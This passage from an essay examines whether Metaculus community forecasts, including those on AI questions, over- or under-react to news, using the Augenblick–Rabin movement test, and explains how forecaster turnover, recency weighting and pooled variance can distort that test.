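By this ratio, the community prediction also moved too much, especially on AI questions. Grilo concluded that he couldn't rule out rational updating, because the average question showed no statistically significant departure from it. But a single question was very unlikely to show one, because it had so little movement. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3, and the average question had about 0.02. All 5,335 questions together had about 127, and the AI questions together had 4.4, so a pooled test would have been more informative.

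Such a test still couldn't show how individuals update, because newcomers can move the curve even if nobody changes their forecast. If the most recent forecasters alternate each month between a group at 60% and a group at 40%, every swing adds 0.04 to the movement. After eleven swings the movement is 0.44, while the uncertainty started at 0.24 and can't fall by more than that. Forecasters would appear to be overreacting, although each person has kept the same forecast.

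Alexander's example shows the opposite error. If newcomers bring the curve down from 80% to 10% in seven steps of ten points, the movement is 0.07, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.07, from 0.16 to 0.09. By this measure, the curve shows no problem, even though it took a week to reflect one piece of news. An autocorrelation test would detect the trend. Recency weighting makes the decline shorter and steeper, which raises the movement, so the result depends partly on Metaculus's formula.

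For date questions, the rule still holds if uncertainty means the variance of a person's distribution (the average squared distance from its mean). Metaculus's records contain the whole pooled curve, so anyone with access could calculate its variance. But the pooled variance also includes disagreement between people. Suppose one person is certain of 2030 and another of 2050. The pooled mean is 2040 and the variance is 100. If the second person withdraws, the mean moves ten years, which counts as a movement of 100 (ten squared), and the variance falls by 100. The departure therefore gives the same result as rational learning.

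Applying the tests to each person's own forecasts would remove the effects of turnover and weighting, but it would still miss some people a critic might call slow. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who misses a piece of news, or whose forecasts we see only occasionally, can satisfy their rule perfectly. A Metaculus user who left a forecast date in the 2040s unchanged for three years, then returned and updated on all the news at once, would pass the tests.
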